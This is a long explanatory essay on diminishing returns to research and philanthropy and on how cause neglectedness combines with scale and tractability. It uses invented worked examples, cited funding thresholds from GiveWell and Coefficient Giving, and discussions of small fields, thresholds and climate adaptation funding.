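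He gives several other examples. American regulators approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate even though spending on drug research grew exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. The law can explain this if firms learn in proportion to how much they produce and their improvements multiply together. People's quality of life seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of what they consume, presumably because they buy clean water before mansions.

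*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known data. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the number of researchers behind it. By then, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

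The chip figure's support for diminishing returns depends on counting progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, counted transistors instead. The number of transistors on a chip was growing more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher was adding about 64,000 times as many. Counted in percentages, the same data show an 18-fold fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues had conceded in their paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

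Donors usually care about amounts, such as the number of lives saved or how far the chance of a disaster falls, so the chip data are little help in deciding where to give. But Bloom and colleagues also measured some kinds of progress in amounts, and the objection doesn't undermine most of those results. They counted new drug approvals and estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from disease. If research effort grows steadily and returns are logarithmic, output per unit of effort should fall by the same factor as effort rises.

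| Field | Measure of output | Research effort rose by a factor of | Output per unit of effort fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1970 to 2014 | Approvals | 9 | 5 |
| Heart disease, 1968 to 2011 | Years of life saved | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Breast cancer, 1975 to 2006 | Years of life saved | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| All cancers, 1975 to 2006 | Years of life saved | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Heart disease fits the law almost exactly. For breast cancer, returns fell faster than the law predicts. They fell more slowly for new drugs and hardly at all for cancer as a whole. The choice of dates matters a good deal, since output per unit of effort in drug research had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 before it partly recovered. For the diseases, effort means the number of scientific publications. Counting only clinical trials gives larger numbers in both columns. For cancer as a whole, effort then rises 14-fold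 and output per unit of effort falls 4.8-fold.

Crops are another case where the objection makes little difference. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields have grown by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Even so, research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, so the number of extra bushels per researcher must have fallen about 20-fold. But for cotton, research effort rose only 1.7-fold when work on pests and weeds is included, and research productivity went up, even measured in percentages.

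So diminishing returns are common in research, and the logarithmic law is often right to within a factor of two or three. It is less clear that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt himself doubts that this fully explains the drug figures. Over several decades, regulators can also raise their standards, and researchers may need longer training before they can contribute anything new.

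New tools can also give later researchers an advantage over the first ones. Guzey and colleagues suggest that even if ideas are getting harder to find within each narrow field, they may be getting easier to find in general, because researchers can build on everything invented so far. Somebody trying to improve computers in 1930 had mechanical gears and relays, and being early helped less than having transistors would have. A newcomer to a neglected risk may likewise do better than the pioneers if a new instrument or a better theory has since arrived.

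### When donors expect a lot more money

Charitable funders have to judge how much returns will diminish whenever their budgets change. GiveWell tries to set the minimum cost-effectiveness for its grants at a level where it can fund everything above it. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it lowered that minimum in 2026 from 8 to 6 times its benchmark because it expected more money. The same amount of good therefore costs a third more at the new minimum than at the old one. GiveWell estimated that the change might lead it to make about $90 million of grants that year that it would otherwise have turned down.

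Coefficient Giving, which was about to give GiveWell much of that money, halved its own minimum for cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that a health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for every $100, which implies that the old standard was about $50. Coefficient Giving had also used the lower standard in 2022 and 2023. It raises its minimum when money is scarce and lowers it when money is plentiful.

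In both cases the last dollar buys less as the budget grows, as the theory predicts, but GiveWell's returns seem to diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns would. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, about 2.4 times as much. With logarithmic returns, the value of the last dollar would have fallen to about 42% of its earlier level, but GiveWell lowered its minimum only to 75%. It may have to lower it further. Coefficient Giving estimates that its own new standard equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, but even a minimum of 4.5 would be 56% of GiveWell's old one, which is still above 42%.

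There are two likely reasons for this. First, GiveWell pays for a lot of repeatable work, such as bed nets and preventive malaria medicine, so its opportunities are more alike than the ones in Cotton-Barratt's model. Coefficient Giving, which also funds science and advocacy, thinks GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than its own partly because of the kinds of projects GiveWell supports. Second, GiveWell increased its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years, and the larger staff found more things worth funding.

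These minimums are forecasts by people who already believe in diminishing returns, so they are weaker evidence than a count of lives saved would be. But the forecasters have a strong reason to be accurate, because they would leave money unspent if they set a minimum too high and waste it on poor grants if they set it too low.

The same reasoning has affected when donors give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects large donations from people and foundations made rich by AI companies, who hold perhaps $400 billion in assets. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he advised donors who have money now to spend it faster, because fewer cost-effective gaps may be left to fill once the new money arrives. He also said that the amount was very uncertain, since it depends on the value of two companies.

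Funders can also create good opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) offers $200,000 to $10 million to people developing a new fund for a neglected health problem, and $10 million to $50 million or more to funds that are ready to operate. It favors funds that could eventually use over $100 million from other donors. If this succeeds, early money will be valuable because it gives later donors better projects to fund, which is a different reason from getting to the best projects first.

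### How long a head start lasts

The first people in a field may get credit for work that somebody else would have done a few years later. Cotton-Barratt argues that if nobody does a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it eventually, so the main benefit of doing it now is getting the results sooner.

Under logarithmic returns, the lead that an early donor gives a field shrinks as others contribute. If a donor adds $1 million to a field that has received $10 million, the field is ahead of where it would have been by k × ln(11/10), or about 0.095 × k. Once others have put in $100 million in total, that $1 million puts the field ahead by only k × ln(101/100), or about 0.01 × k. The lead shrinks by about nine tenths because the later donors would have funded the easy projects themselves.

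How much it matters to start early depends on what would happen in the meantime. A donor who arrives in 2030 can't help a child who dies of malaria this year. But if the thirty people study vulnerable transformers five years before anyone else would have, the head start prevents damage only if a severe storm hits in those five years, or if power companies need the extra time to act on the results. If the chance of such a storm is 1% each year, the chance of one in those five years is about 5%. If nobody else would ever have done the study, the benefit lasts for as long as the results stay useful.

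## How neglect combines with the size and tractability of a risk

Because of diminishing returns, the thirtieth person to work on solar storms would probably achieve more than the three-thousandth. That alone is not a reason for a donor to prefer solar storms to pandemics, because the two problems may differ in how much is at stake and how much progress extra work would make.

80,000 Hours compares problems by splitting the good done by one more person or dollar into three ratios:

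- scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When someone multiplies the three together, the middle terms cancel:

Multiplying a risk's size, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, gives the good done by each extra unit of resources: (good done / share solved) × (share solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra unit) = good done / extra unit.

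Three numbers are enough to use this. Let S be a problem's scale, T the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and R the resources it gets now. One more person in a field of R people is 1/R of a doubling, so that person solves about T/R of the problem, and

marginal value = S × T / R.

Suppose that 200 people work on a risk, that doubling their number would solve 10% of it, and that solving all of it would save 4,000 lives. The next 200 people would then save 4,000 × 0.1 = 400 lives, or 400 / 200 = 2 each.

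The figure of 2 lives is an average across those 200 newcomers. If returns are logarithmic, the first newcomer achieves about 1.44 times the average and the last about 0.72 times. But those factors are the same in every field, so they don't affect how the risks rank.

### Three risks and three groups

The numbers in this table are invented. One unit of scale stands for 100,000 years of healthy life, so eliminating risk A or B would save 100 million years and eliminating risk C would save 1 million.

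| Risk | Scale (S) | Solved per doubling (T) | People now (R) | Value of one more person (S × T / R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 0.0025 |
| B | 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| C | 10 | 5% | 50 | 0.01 |

One more person saves 250 years of healthy life by working on A, 5,000 by working on B, and 1,000 by working on C. An extra person therefore saves more by joining the smallest group (C) than the largest (A), but less than by joining the middle one (B). C would match B only if its scale were 50 instead of 10.

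Risk C ranks above A because it has 400 times fewer people working on it but only 100 times less at stake. It ranks below B, which has 100 times more at stake than C but only 20 times more people. When two risks are equally tractable, the one with fewer people working on it should come first only if the number of people differs by a larger factor than the scale does.

A donor who always helped the smallest group would choose C and do a fifth of the good that the same help could have done on B. That rule is still better than always helping the most popular cause, which in this example would do only 5% as much good as helping B.

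### The best division of everyone

The value of one more person in B falls as people join, and it reaches C's level when B has 5,000 people. The first 4,000 newcomers should therefore all join B. After that, about 100 should join B for each one who joins C. Nobody new should join A until B has 20,000 people and C has 200, which takes 19,150 newcomers. This is why 80,000 Hours advises a large group of people to spread out over several problems, even though each person can work on only one or two.

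The same reasoning gives the best way to divide all 21,050 people among the risks, if anyone could assign them freely. Moving a person from one risk to another helps as long as S × T / R is higher at the second. Moves stop helping when S × T / R is equal for every risk, which happens when the number of people on each risk is proportional to S × T. For A, B and C, S × T is 50, 50 and 0.5, a total of 100.5. So A and B should each get 50/100.5 of the people, or about 10,473, and C should get about 105.

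| Risk | People now | People now per unit of S × T | Best number of people | Change in years of healthy life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 400 | 10,473 | −4.7 million |
| B | 1,000 | 20 | 10,473 | +16.9 million |
| C | 50 | 100 | 105 | +0.05 million |

The ideal is about 209 people per unit of S × T for every risk. A has nearly twice that, C has about half, and B has a tenth. C has by far the smallest group, but B is the most under-resourced, because what matters is how many people a risk has relative to its stakes. Almost all the benefit of the new division comes from moving people from A to B. Doubling C's group contributes less than half a percent of the net gain.

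Grantmakers apply the same principle to money. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, where Oehlsen was a managing director, tried to shift funds between causes until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Her example is a grantmaker choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in that region, while tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year of preventive malaria medicine costs about $5 to $6.50 per child. The grantmaker would fund malaria projects first, turning to cancer only when the best remaining malaria project saved no more children per dollar than cancer treatment did, a point no existing foundation is rich enough to reach.

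Dividing people in proportion to S × T is right only if returns are logarithmic. A more general assumption is that marginal value is inversely proportional to R raised to some power, where a power of 1 gives logarithmic returns. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy used a power of 0.375 for GiveWell, though its default for grantmaking was logarithmic returns. The post also shows that returns are logarithmic if doubling the minimum quality of projects halves the room for spending on them. With a power of 0.375, doubling the minimum leaves only about a sixth of the room.

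At a power of 0.375, a field with ten times the money has 42% of the marginal value, instead of the 10% that logarithmic returns would give. The more slowly returns diminish, the less reason there is to spread out across risks. If B's returns fell this slowly, B would stay ahead of C until it had about 73,000 people, instead of 5,000.

### Scores in place of multiplication

80,000 Hours scores the three factors in points, with every two points representing a tenfold difference. Scale runs from 0 to 16, neglectedness from 0 to 12 and solvability, its name for tractability, from 0 to 8. Because the points are logarithms, adding them is the same as multiplying the factors. If everyone in the invented example works full time, the three risks score as follows.

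| Risk | Scale | Solvability | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| B | 12 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 23.4 |
| C | 8 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 22.0 |

B scores 2.6 points higher than A, which is the same twentyfold advantage as before. But 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when scores differ by at least 4 points, or a hundredfold, and it treats a difference of 3 or less as closer to a tie. By that standard, nobody could be sure which of these three risks should come first, despite the precise-looking scores.

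Much of the uncertainty is about scale, because different kinds of benefit have to go into the same unit. Open Philanthropy's method, as Oehlsen explains it, is to value a rise in income at

$50,000 × number of people × ln(1 + proportional rise) × number of years.

An extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year then counts as much as an extra $100 for someone living on $50,000. Doubling anyone's income for a year counts as about $35,000, whether they are rich or poor.

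Other conversions are much less certain. 80,000 Hours gives 12 points both to saving 100 million years of healthy life annually and to cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1%. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and people who disagree about the value of future generations will differ on the trade-offs by far more than a factor of ten. In the example, C would match B if C's kind of benefit were five times more valuable.

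80,000 Hours' scores also imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but the organization doesn't believe the real differences are that large. A very high score may come from an unnoticed mistake. And the future is hard enough to predict that work on an unpromising problem sometimes turns out to be useful.

Some people distrust the scores because a tiny field can win on neglectedness alone. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* gives the example of a problem that scores 0 for scale, 0 for solvability and 12 for neglectedness, which beats one that scores 4, 4 and 2 by 12 points to 10. The ranking is right, because by 80,000 Hours' tables one more person saves about four days of healthy life in the first problem and about nine hours in the second. Both amounts are so small that neither problem is worth working on, so it is a mistake to treat a high neglectedness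 score as good news without looking at the total.

Low crowdedness can make up for lower scale or tractability, though the same post argues that it never can. C is worth less than A when the same number of people work on each. But 20,000 people work on A and 50 work on C, and at those numbers one more person does four times as much good on C.

### Why tractability usually matters less

Scale and neglect tend to dominate these rankings because they vary more than tractability does. 80,000 Hours' tables cover eight powers of ten for scale, six for neglectedness and four for solvability. There is also a good argument that tractability varies by only about two powers of ten across most problems anyone would seriously consider.

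If doubling the resources devoted to a typical problem solves 10% of it, doubling them for a problem ten times less tractable would solve only 1%. With logarithmic returns, ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, would solve a tenth of that problem. Few problems are that hard once people know how to start on them. If 30,000 people worked on solar storms instead of 30, they would very likely deal with more than a tenth of the danger. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than usual. Such problems exist, but when much is at stake, somebody has usually solved them already. Most problems therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

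Knowing little about a problem is also a reason to estimate its tractability near the middle of the range. Someone who has spent 100 hours on a puzzle without solving it has little reason to be confident of solving it in the next 100. But putting the chance below 1% requires knowing why the puzzle is hard.

Suppose problems are spread evenly across eight powers of ten for scale, six for neglect and two for tractability, and the three factors are unrelated. Then scale accounts for about 62% of the variation in the scores, neglect for 35% and tractability for 4%. Ranking problems by scale and neglect alone (S/R) would be nearly as good as using the full formula.

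But the factors are probably related, because large problems tend to attract more people. If the number of people were proportional to scale, the ratio of scale to people (S/R) would be the same for every problem, and priority would depend only on tractability. So a donor can safely ignore tractability only when S/R differs by much more than a hundredfold. B's S/R is only five times C's, and C would match B if doubling the number of people working on it solved 25% of the problem instead of 5%.

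The argument for a narrow range also fails completely for some problems, including those that nobody knows how to start solving. For example, nobody knows what the first experiment toward teleportation would be, and a thousand times as many physicists might not know either. Their best hope would be to study something else that might eventually suggest a place to start.

Another kind of problem has linear returns, where every unit of effort achieves the same amount. Suppose clearing a rubbish dump takes 1,000 truckloads. If donors have paid for 5, doubling the money clears another 0.5% of the dump. If they have paid for 250, doubling it clears 25%. T has risen fiftyfold, but so has R, and each truckload still removes 0.1% of the dump. The formula still gives the right answer if T is measured separately at each level of funding. Anyone who assumes that T is about the same for every problem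 will wrongly conclude that a truckload bought after the first 5 is worth 50 times as much as one bought after the first 250.

The hundredfold rule can also mislead people about very broad problems. Suppose a charity vaccinates children in 100 villages and then redefines its problem to include 100,000 more villages in war zones that no nurse can reach. The scale goes up about a thousandfold and the spending stays the same. If the charity assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, its work looks at least ten times better. In fact tractability has fallen about a thousandfold, because the same nurses are still visiting the same villages. This error can arise with aims such as a good long-term future, because they include much that nobody yet knows how to influence.

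### Objections and rival formulas

Some critics object that the formula is empty because the percentage increase in resources appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels out. Any other quantity could take its place without changing the answer.

This is true as algebra, but the formula is meant to help people make estimates. Hardly anyone could directly guess how much good another $1,000 for solar storm research would do. But people can look up the field's current funding, and an engineer may have a reasonable idea of what it could do with twice as much. Engineers have no similar basis for estimating the good done per French church. 80,000 Hours recommends its method for cases where ordinary cost-effectiveness figures are hard to get, such as political advocacy, original research, and fields where nobody has found an intervention yet. Oehlsen likewise treats the three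 factors as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

The reply has limited force because T is usually the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, as 80,000 Hours admits. If the estimate of T comes from known costs, the formula adds unnecessary steps. A donor who already knows what it costs to save a life with bed nets doesn't need to calculate that cost from the total burden of malaria, the total spending on it and the effect of doubling that spending.

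If nobody works on a problem, R is zero, so the formula divides by zero. T has no meaning either, since doubling zero still gives zero. It also seems that someone could pick out one poor person who gets no aid, call helping that person a separate cause, and declare it infinitely neglected, even though this person is no cheaper to help than anyone else.

The trick depends on keeping T fixed while R shrinks. If the person needs $1,000 and has received $1, doubling the aid solves 0.1% of the problem. If the person has received $100, doubling it solves 10%. Either way, T / R is 0.1% of the problem per dollar, so a dollar achieves no more when the person has received less. When R is zero, a donor should skip the formula and ask what the first $1,000 or the first small team would achieve. 80,000 Hours avoids the difficulty by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a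 thorough search shows otherwise, because some group is usually working even on obscure problems.

The assumption of logarithmic returns breaks down at the start of a field. In Cotton-Barratt's example of 100 problems solved from the easiest to the hardest, the value of extra work is roughly proportional to 1/(R + 20) rather than 1/R, so it stays finite when R is zero. Adding a constant like this greatly lowers the estimated value of extra work in tiny fields but barely changes it in large ones. If the right constant for the three risks were 100 people, C's value per extra person would fall from 0.01 to 0.0033, while A's would stay at about 0.0025. An extra person on C would then be worth about a third more than one on A, the largest group, instead of four times as much, and an extra person on B would be worth nearly 14 times as much as one on C.

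Counting neglect twice is probably the most common mistake. Suppose someone judges that C is unusually tractable, at 20% per doubling, because so few people work on it that the easy projects are still undone. C's value per extra person then rises to 0.04, almost as high as B's. But the formula already accounts for C's small size by dividing by 50 instead of 1,000. T is the share solved by a doubling, which adds 50 people to C and 1,000 to B, and if returns are logarithmic, both doublings solve the same share. A higher T for C has to come from some other advantage, such as better tools or less political opposition. A safe test is whether C would seem more tractable than other problems with about 50 people working on them.

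Scale can cause similar confusion, since a problem may still be large only because few people have worked on it. S can refer to the whole problem or to the part that remains, provided that T refers to the same thing. If 90% of a problem with a scale of 1,000 has been solved, and doubling the resources would solve another 1% of the whole, that is also 10% of what is left. The product is 10 either way, but multiplying the scale of the whole by the share of the remainder wrongly gives 100.

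One way to prevent double counting is to stop treating neglect as a separate factor. Tractability then means the share of the problem that one more dollar solves, which depends on neglect as well as political opposition, financial incentives and how many people would have to cooperate. A researcher can start by ranking problems by S/R, which puts B first, C second and A last, and then judge whether the other influences on tractability are strong enough to change the order. This ranking is rougher than a table of scores, but the researcher rarely knows enough to make a more precise one. However, S/R is a good starting point only if returns diminish at a similar rate in each field.

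*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* replaces the percentages with a curve for each problem, which plots the good done by one more dollar against the dollars already spent. A problem's crowdedness is its position along the curve. A donor compares the heights of the curves at current spending, gives to the problem with the highest, and continues until the heights are all equal. This works for curves of any shape, including one that drops sharply when a field runs out of trained staff.

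The curve also shows that a ranking applies only to a particular time. The post suggests that AI risk may have been the best place for another dollar in 2013 and a worse one after OpenAI brought in new money. But for most risks, nobody has the data to draw the curve. The logarithmic formula is popular largely because it replaces the whole curve with a single guess about the next doubling of resources.

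The most direct approach is to compare projects rather than problems. Donors fund specific projects, such as a survey of transformers or a stock of spares, rather than "solar storms" in general. If a $100,000 survey would prevent $10 million of expected damage, a donor can compare it with another project without needing to know how much the world spends on solar storms. The donor should still ask how strong the evidence is, whether the next survey would be as effective as the last one, and whether somebody else would pay for it.

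This is the best method when the information exists, but nobody can examine every project on every risk. The three factors are more useful earlier, for deciding which risks to examine closely. For that purpose, an error of a factor of three is usually harmless, and words may be enough in place of numbers.

Coefficient Giving uses importance, neglectedness and tractability to choose both causes and individual grants. It now defines neglectedness as whether a cause receives adequate attention and resources. That works well as a checklist question, but it can't go into the formula. Judging what is adequate requires considering how much is at stake, so multiplying the answer by scale would count the stakes twice.

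All these methods treat problems as separate, so progress on one doesn't change the value of progress on another. *When causes multiply* considers cases where this is wrong. Better forecasting, for example, helps a government only if officials are willing to use the forecasts. If the result is proportional to X^a × Y^b, where X and Y are the amounts spent on each part, the best plan splits the money in the ratio a to b, and a donor who put everything into the part that looks better would achieve nothing.

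The effect is normally small between large risks. A commenter on the post, using donations for malaria prevention as an example, pointed out that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement but would raise the chance of survival only from 90% to 91%. That would make saving a child from malaria about 1% more valuable at most, and the two causes probably differ in cost-effectiveness by far more. Multiplication matters more inside an organisation or a small field, where one funder can change the balance between recruiting people and training them.

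### Personal fit

The formula gives the value of an average extra person, and people are rarely equally useful everywhere. 80,000 Hours therefore adds up to 4 points for *personal fit*, which covers a person's skills, knowledge, connections and motivation. Someone who couldn't stand the work or has no relevant skills gets 0, a reasonably motivated person with some skills gets 2, and someone who could become a world leader in the field gets 4. Since two points mean a factor of ten, the formula becomes

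marginal value = S × T / R × fit.

For a space physicist who would be outstanding on C and competent on A and B, C scores 26.0, B 25.4 and A 22.8 once fit is included. The physicist should therefore work on C, the smallest group's risk, even though an average person would do five times as much good on B. For an epidemiologist who would be outstanding on A and competent on the other two, B still scores slightly higher than A, at 25.4 to 24.8.

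These examples may exaggerate the importance of fit. 80,000 Hours bases its range on the observation that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median performer. That compares different people in the same field, whereas someone choosing a career needs to compare how well they would do in different fields. Intelligence and hard work are useful in most fields, so a brilliant epidemiologist would probably be better than average at protecting power grids too. People also tend to underestimate how well they could learn a new subject and how much they might come to enjoy it. A tenfold difference in fit between two suitable fields is possible, but specialised skills would have to explain it.

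Personal fit matters much less for donating than for working on a risk, because a space physicist's dollar buys the same transformer as anyone else's. The thirty people who worry about solar storms have spent years learning how storms damage power grids, so they could be right to keep working on the problem while a donor without that expertise is right to give to something else.

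## When a field is too small for extra help to matter

The formula S × T / R gives tiny fields high scores because people who use it usually assume that returns diminish from the start. Some new fields may instead have *increasing returns*, meaning that each added person achieves more than the one before. Suppose the thirty people who worry about solar storms are volunteers in a dozen countries, with no office, no data from power companies and no contacts in government. One more volunteer might achieve little. If the field grew to three hundred people, it might have an institute where a new physicist could start useful work on the first day.

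The essay *Concave and convex altruism* draws the total good done by such a field as an S-shaped curve. Miners digging for deep gold, for example, get nothing until they reach it, then a lot, then less as the easy gold runs out. The smallest groups are at the bottom of the S, so increasing returns, where they exist, most weaken the case for the groups that the four-step argument would put first.

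### What small fields lack

Knowledge is the most obvious shortage in a very small field. Saulius Šimčikas had been looking at overlooked harms to animals, such as the treatment of live fish used as bait and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these problems, so anyone who started would have to collect the basic facts, found an organisation of beginners, and persuade donors who had never heard of the problem. A donor who finds a cost-effective suicide hotline has none of these difficulties, because experienced people already run hotlines and can train others. In a 2020 essay, Šimčikas concluded that a cause can be too neglected, though he considered this only a minor argument against starting on a new one.

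Oesterheld guesses that in most causes the first $10,000 or so goes on setting priorities, getting organised, and projects that turn out to be poor choices. The next $10,000 can do more because people have learned from those mistakes.

A field also has an advantage if its set-up work is already done. One argument for working on AI risk rather than on war between great powers is that, even if the two are equally serious, people have already worked out much of how to help with AI risk.

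*A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* expresses the role of knowledge with a formula from economics. The good a field does is A × f(x), where x stands for inputs such as people and money, and A, which economists usually think of as technology, for how productive those inputs are. Suppose f is the square root of the number of people. If A is the same everywhere, one more person does about 3.2 times as much good in a field of 30 as in a field of 300. But if better data and methods make A four times as high in the larger field, the extra person does about a quarter more good there than in the smaller one. The newcomer should then join the larger field, even though both fields have diminishing returns to people.

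Small organisations are also inefficient. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming 'declining returns' in small charities* objects to the common belief that a charity's fifth employee must achieve less than its fourth. A charity's only employee has to do the research, the fundraising and the accounts, and probably does them badly, whereas a larger staff can specialise. Some costs, such as registering the charity, are also the same at any size. If a charity spends $100,000 a year on a director and an office and $50,000 on each study, $150,000 pays for one study and $600,000 pays for ten, so the average cost of a study falls from $150,000 to $60,000. The first $100,000 donated pays for no studies unless somebody gives more.

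Credibility may grow with numbers too. 80,000 Hours observed that an idea with 1,000 supporters seems less strange than one with 10, so the next supporter is easier to win. Its example was Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income. The group then had five staff and about 1,000 members, and its cost per new member was falling. 80,000 Hours guessed that the group might one day have as many members as rich countries had vegetarians, which would mean it had reached only 0.01% of its potential. The falling cost is only weak evidence of increasing returns, since the idea could have been getting better known for other reasons.

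In politics the effect can be abrupt. A campaign that persuades 40 or even 49 members of a 100-seat parliament gets no law passed. The votes that complete the majority produce the whole benefit, and any after that add nothing.

### A field that needs 200 people

Suppose 50 people work on a risk, and the field achieves nothing until it has 200 people, at which point it produces 100 units of benefit (the numbers are invented). The benefit of adding people depends on how many one decision-maker can add and how many others will join.

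| People added | Size of the field without them | Units gained | Units per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 190 to 199 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 200 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 0.67 |

Suppose there is another risk on which every extra person reliably produces 0.3 units. If nobody else will join the field of 50, a donor who can pay for ten people should send them to the other risk, where they will produce 3 units instead of none. A foundation that can pay for 150 should send them all to the field of 50, where they will produce 100 units instead of 45. The donor and the foundation can therefore be right to choose different risks even if they have the same values and information.

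Uncertainty about what others will do can remove this difference. Suppose the field could end up with any number of people from 50 to 249 without the decision-maker's help, and all 200 numbers are equally likely. The ten people then have a 5% chance of making the difference, which is worth 5 units, or 0.5 per person. The 150 have a 75% chance, which is worth 75 units, also 0.5 per person. Both the donor and the foundation should then choose this field over the other risk.

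Small donors can also act together. Fifteen donors who can each pay for ten people could jointly pay for the missing 150, but each would waste their money if the others backed out. *Concave and convex altruism* suggests funding platforms that hold everyone's contribution and return it if the total misses its target. In a donor lottery, the fifteen pool their money and one winner, chosen at random, decides how to spend it all. Each donor then has a 1 in 15 chance of producing 100 units, or 6.7 units in expectation, compared with 3 from giving alone to the other risk. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, gives a more ordinary reason for such lotteries, which is that only the winner has to spend time investigating where to give.

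The usual advice to give wherever the next dollar does the most good can fail badly here. Donors who fund ten people at a time would always choose the other risk, so the field of 50 would never grow large enough to produce the 100 units. *Concave and convex altruism* suggests comparing projects by their average benefit at the size they need to succeed. For the field of 50, this average is 100 units times the chance that a field of 200 will work, divided by the 150 people it still needs. If the chance is 60%, the average is 0.4 units per person, more than the other risk's 0.3.

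At 45% the two risks are equal, so a foundation that puts the chance at 44% should add nobody, and one that puts it at 46% should add all 150. If returns diminished instead, such a small change of opinion would move only a few people. A threshold can therefore make it worth paying a good deal for a better estimate before deciding.

### Problems that pay off only at the end

Critics of the three-factor framework have used the term *clustered value* for problems where the work does little good until all of it is finished. Their examples include vaccines, fusion power and eradicating a disease. They argue that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant here because, although people may do the easy parts first, someone has to do the hard parts too. If the job takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of it is equally valuable.

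This is a reasonable way to share out credit for a project that is certain to finish. But a newcomer wants to know what would change if they joined, and on that question the claim fails even when everyone knows the size of the job. Suppose a fusion reactor takes 1,000 person-years to develop. Ten people would finish it in 100 years, and an eleventh would bring the date forward by about nine years. A hundred people would finish it in ten years, and one more would bring the date forward by about five weeks. The eleventh person would work much longer than the hundred-and-first, but each year of their work would still bring the date forward by ten times as much. Logarithmic returns would give the same tenfold advantage.

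However, the advantage of joining the smaller team depends on whether finishing early is as valuable in 91 years as in ten. In 91 years, somebody may already have invented a better source of power, or, if the project is a defence against a disaster, the disaster may already have happened.

Uncertainty about the size of the job weakens the claim further, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. In the field of 50, suppose nobody else will join and the number of people needed is somewhere between 50 and 800, with an equal chance of falling in each of the four doublings in that range. Adding ten people then has a 6.6% chance of being enough, which is worth 0.66 units per person. Adding 150 has a 50% chance, which is worth only 0.33 units per person. The ten now do twice as much good per person as the 150, whereas they achieved nothing on their own when the threshold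 was known to be 200.

So diminishing returns stop applying only when people know roughly how much is left to do and one small contribution cannot bring success noticeably closer. The COVID-19 vaccine nearly met both conditions. When the virus appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was as neglected as the formula allows. But raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because a successful program needed trials with tens of thousands of volunteers and factories that could supply billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved far more. People knew the order of magnitude of the cost because drug companies had developed vaccines before.

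Early money is sometimes valuable because it persuades others to spend, but that was a weak argument for giving the first million dollars to the vaccine. The vaccine was neglected only until governments noticed the virus, and they were then going to spend billions whatever the first donors did.

For most problems on the critics' list, the rewards are less clustered than that. Eradicating a disease has a large reward at the end, since nobody needs vaccinating afterwards, but each campaign also prevents deaths. A donor who pays for one campaign does some good even if the disease is never eradicated.

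### Money with nowhere to go

A field may have useful work to do but too few organisations to do it. In 2022, Karthik's *Cause area climate adaptation in low income countries* examined ways to protect people in poorer countries from a warming climate, including extreme heat. The case for acting was strong. Heat had killed about 65,000 people in nine countries in 2019, and climate models implied that thorough adaptation of all kinds could reduce the damage from climate change by 44 to 73%. Research supported several measures, such as subsidising battery- or solar-powered fans.

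But Karthik found almost no organisations doing this work. The nearest candidate for a grant was a program on access to electricity, which seemed to be only at the pilot stage. Karthik concluded that an extra donation would almost certainly do less good than one to GiveWell's top charities, and advised funders to help people start new organisations instead.

The search probably missed a lot. Readers pointed out a charity that installs solar reflectors to cool poor communities, and an OECD estimate that 21% of about $79 billion in annual climate finance for developing countries, or about $17 billion, went to adaptation. One reader who had worked as a civil servant in a developing country thought the money was badly invested and tiny compared with the need.

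Later evidence makes the shortage of organisations look less severe. In August 2025 the climate foundation ClimateWorks invited proposals for protecting cities in Africa and Asia from extreme heat. Within six weeks it received 1,827 letters of interest from 70 countries, asking for nearly $2 billion, Brown, Hitt and Gasteiger report in *Building resilience to extreme heat* (2026). They conclude that the field is ready to use funding. About 63% of the applicants were new to ClimateWorks, and local organisations submitted 65% of the proposals. One person searching from a desk could easily miss groups that were new even to a foundation specialising in climate.

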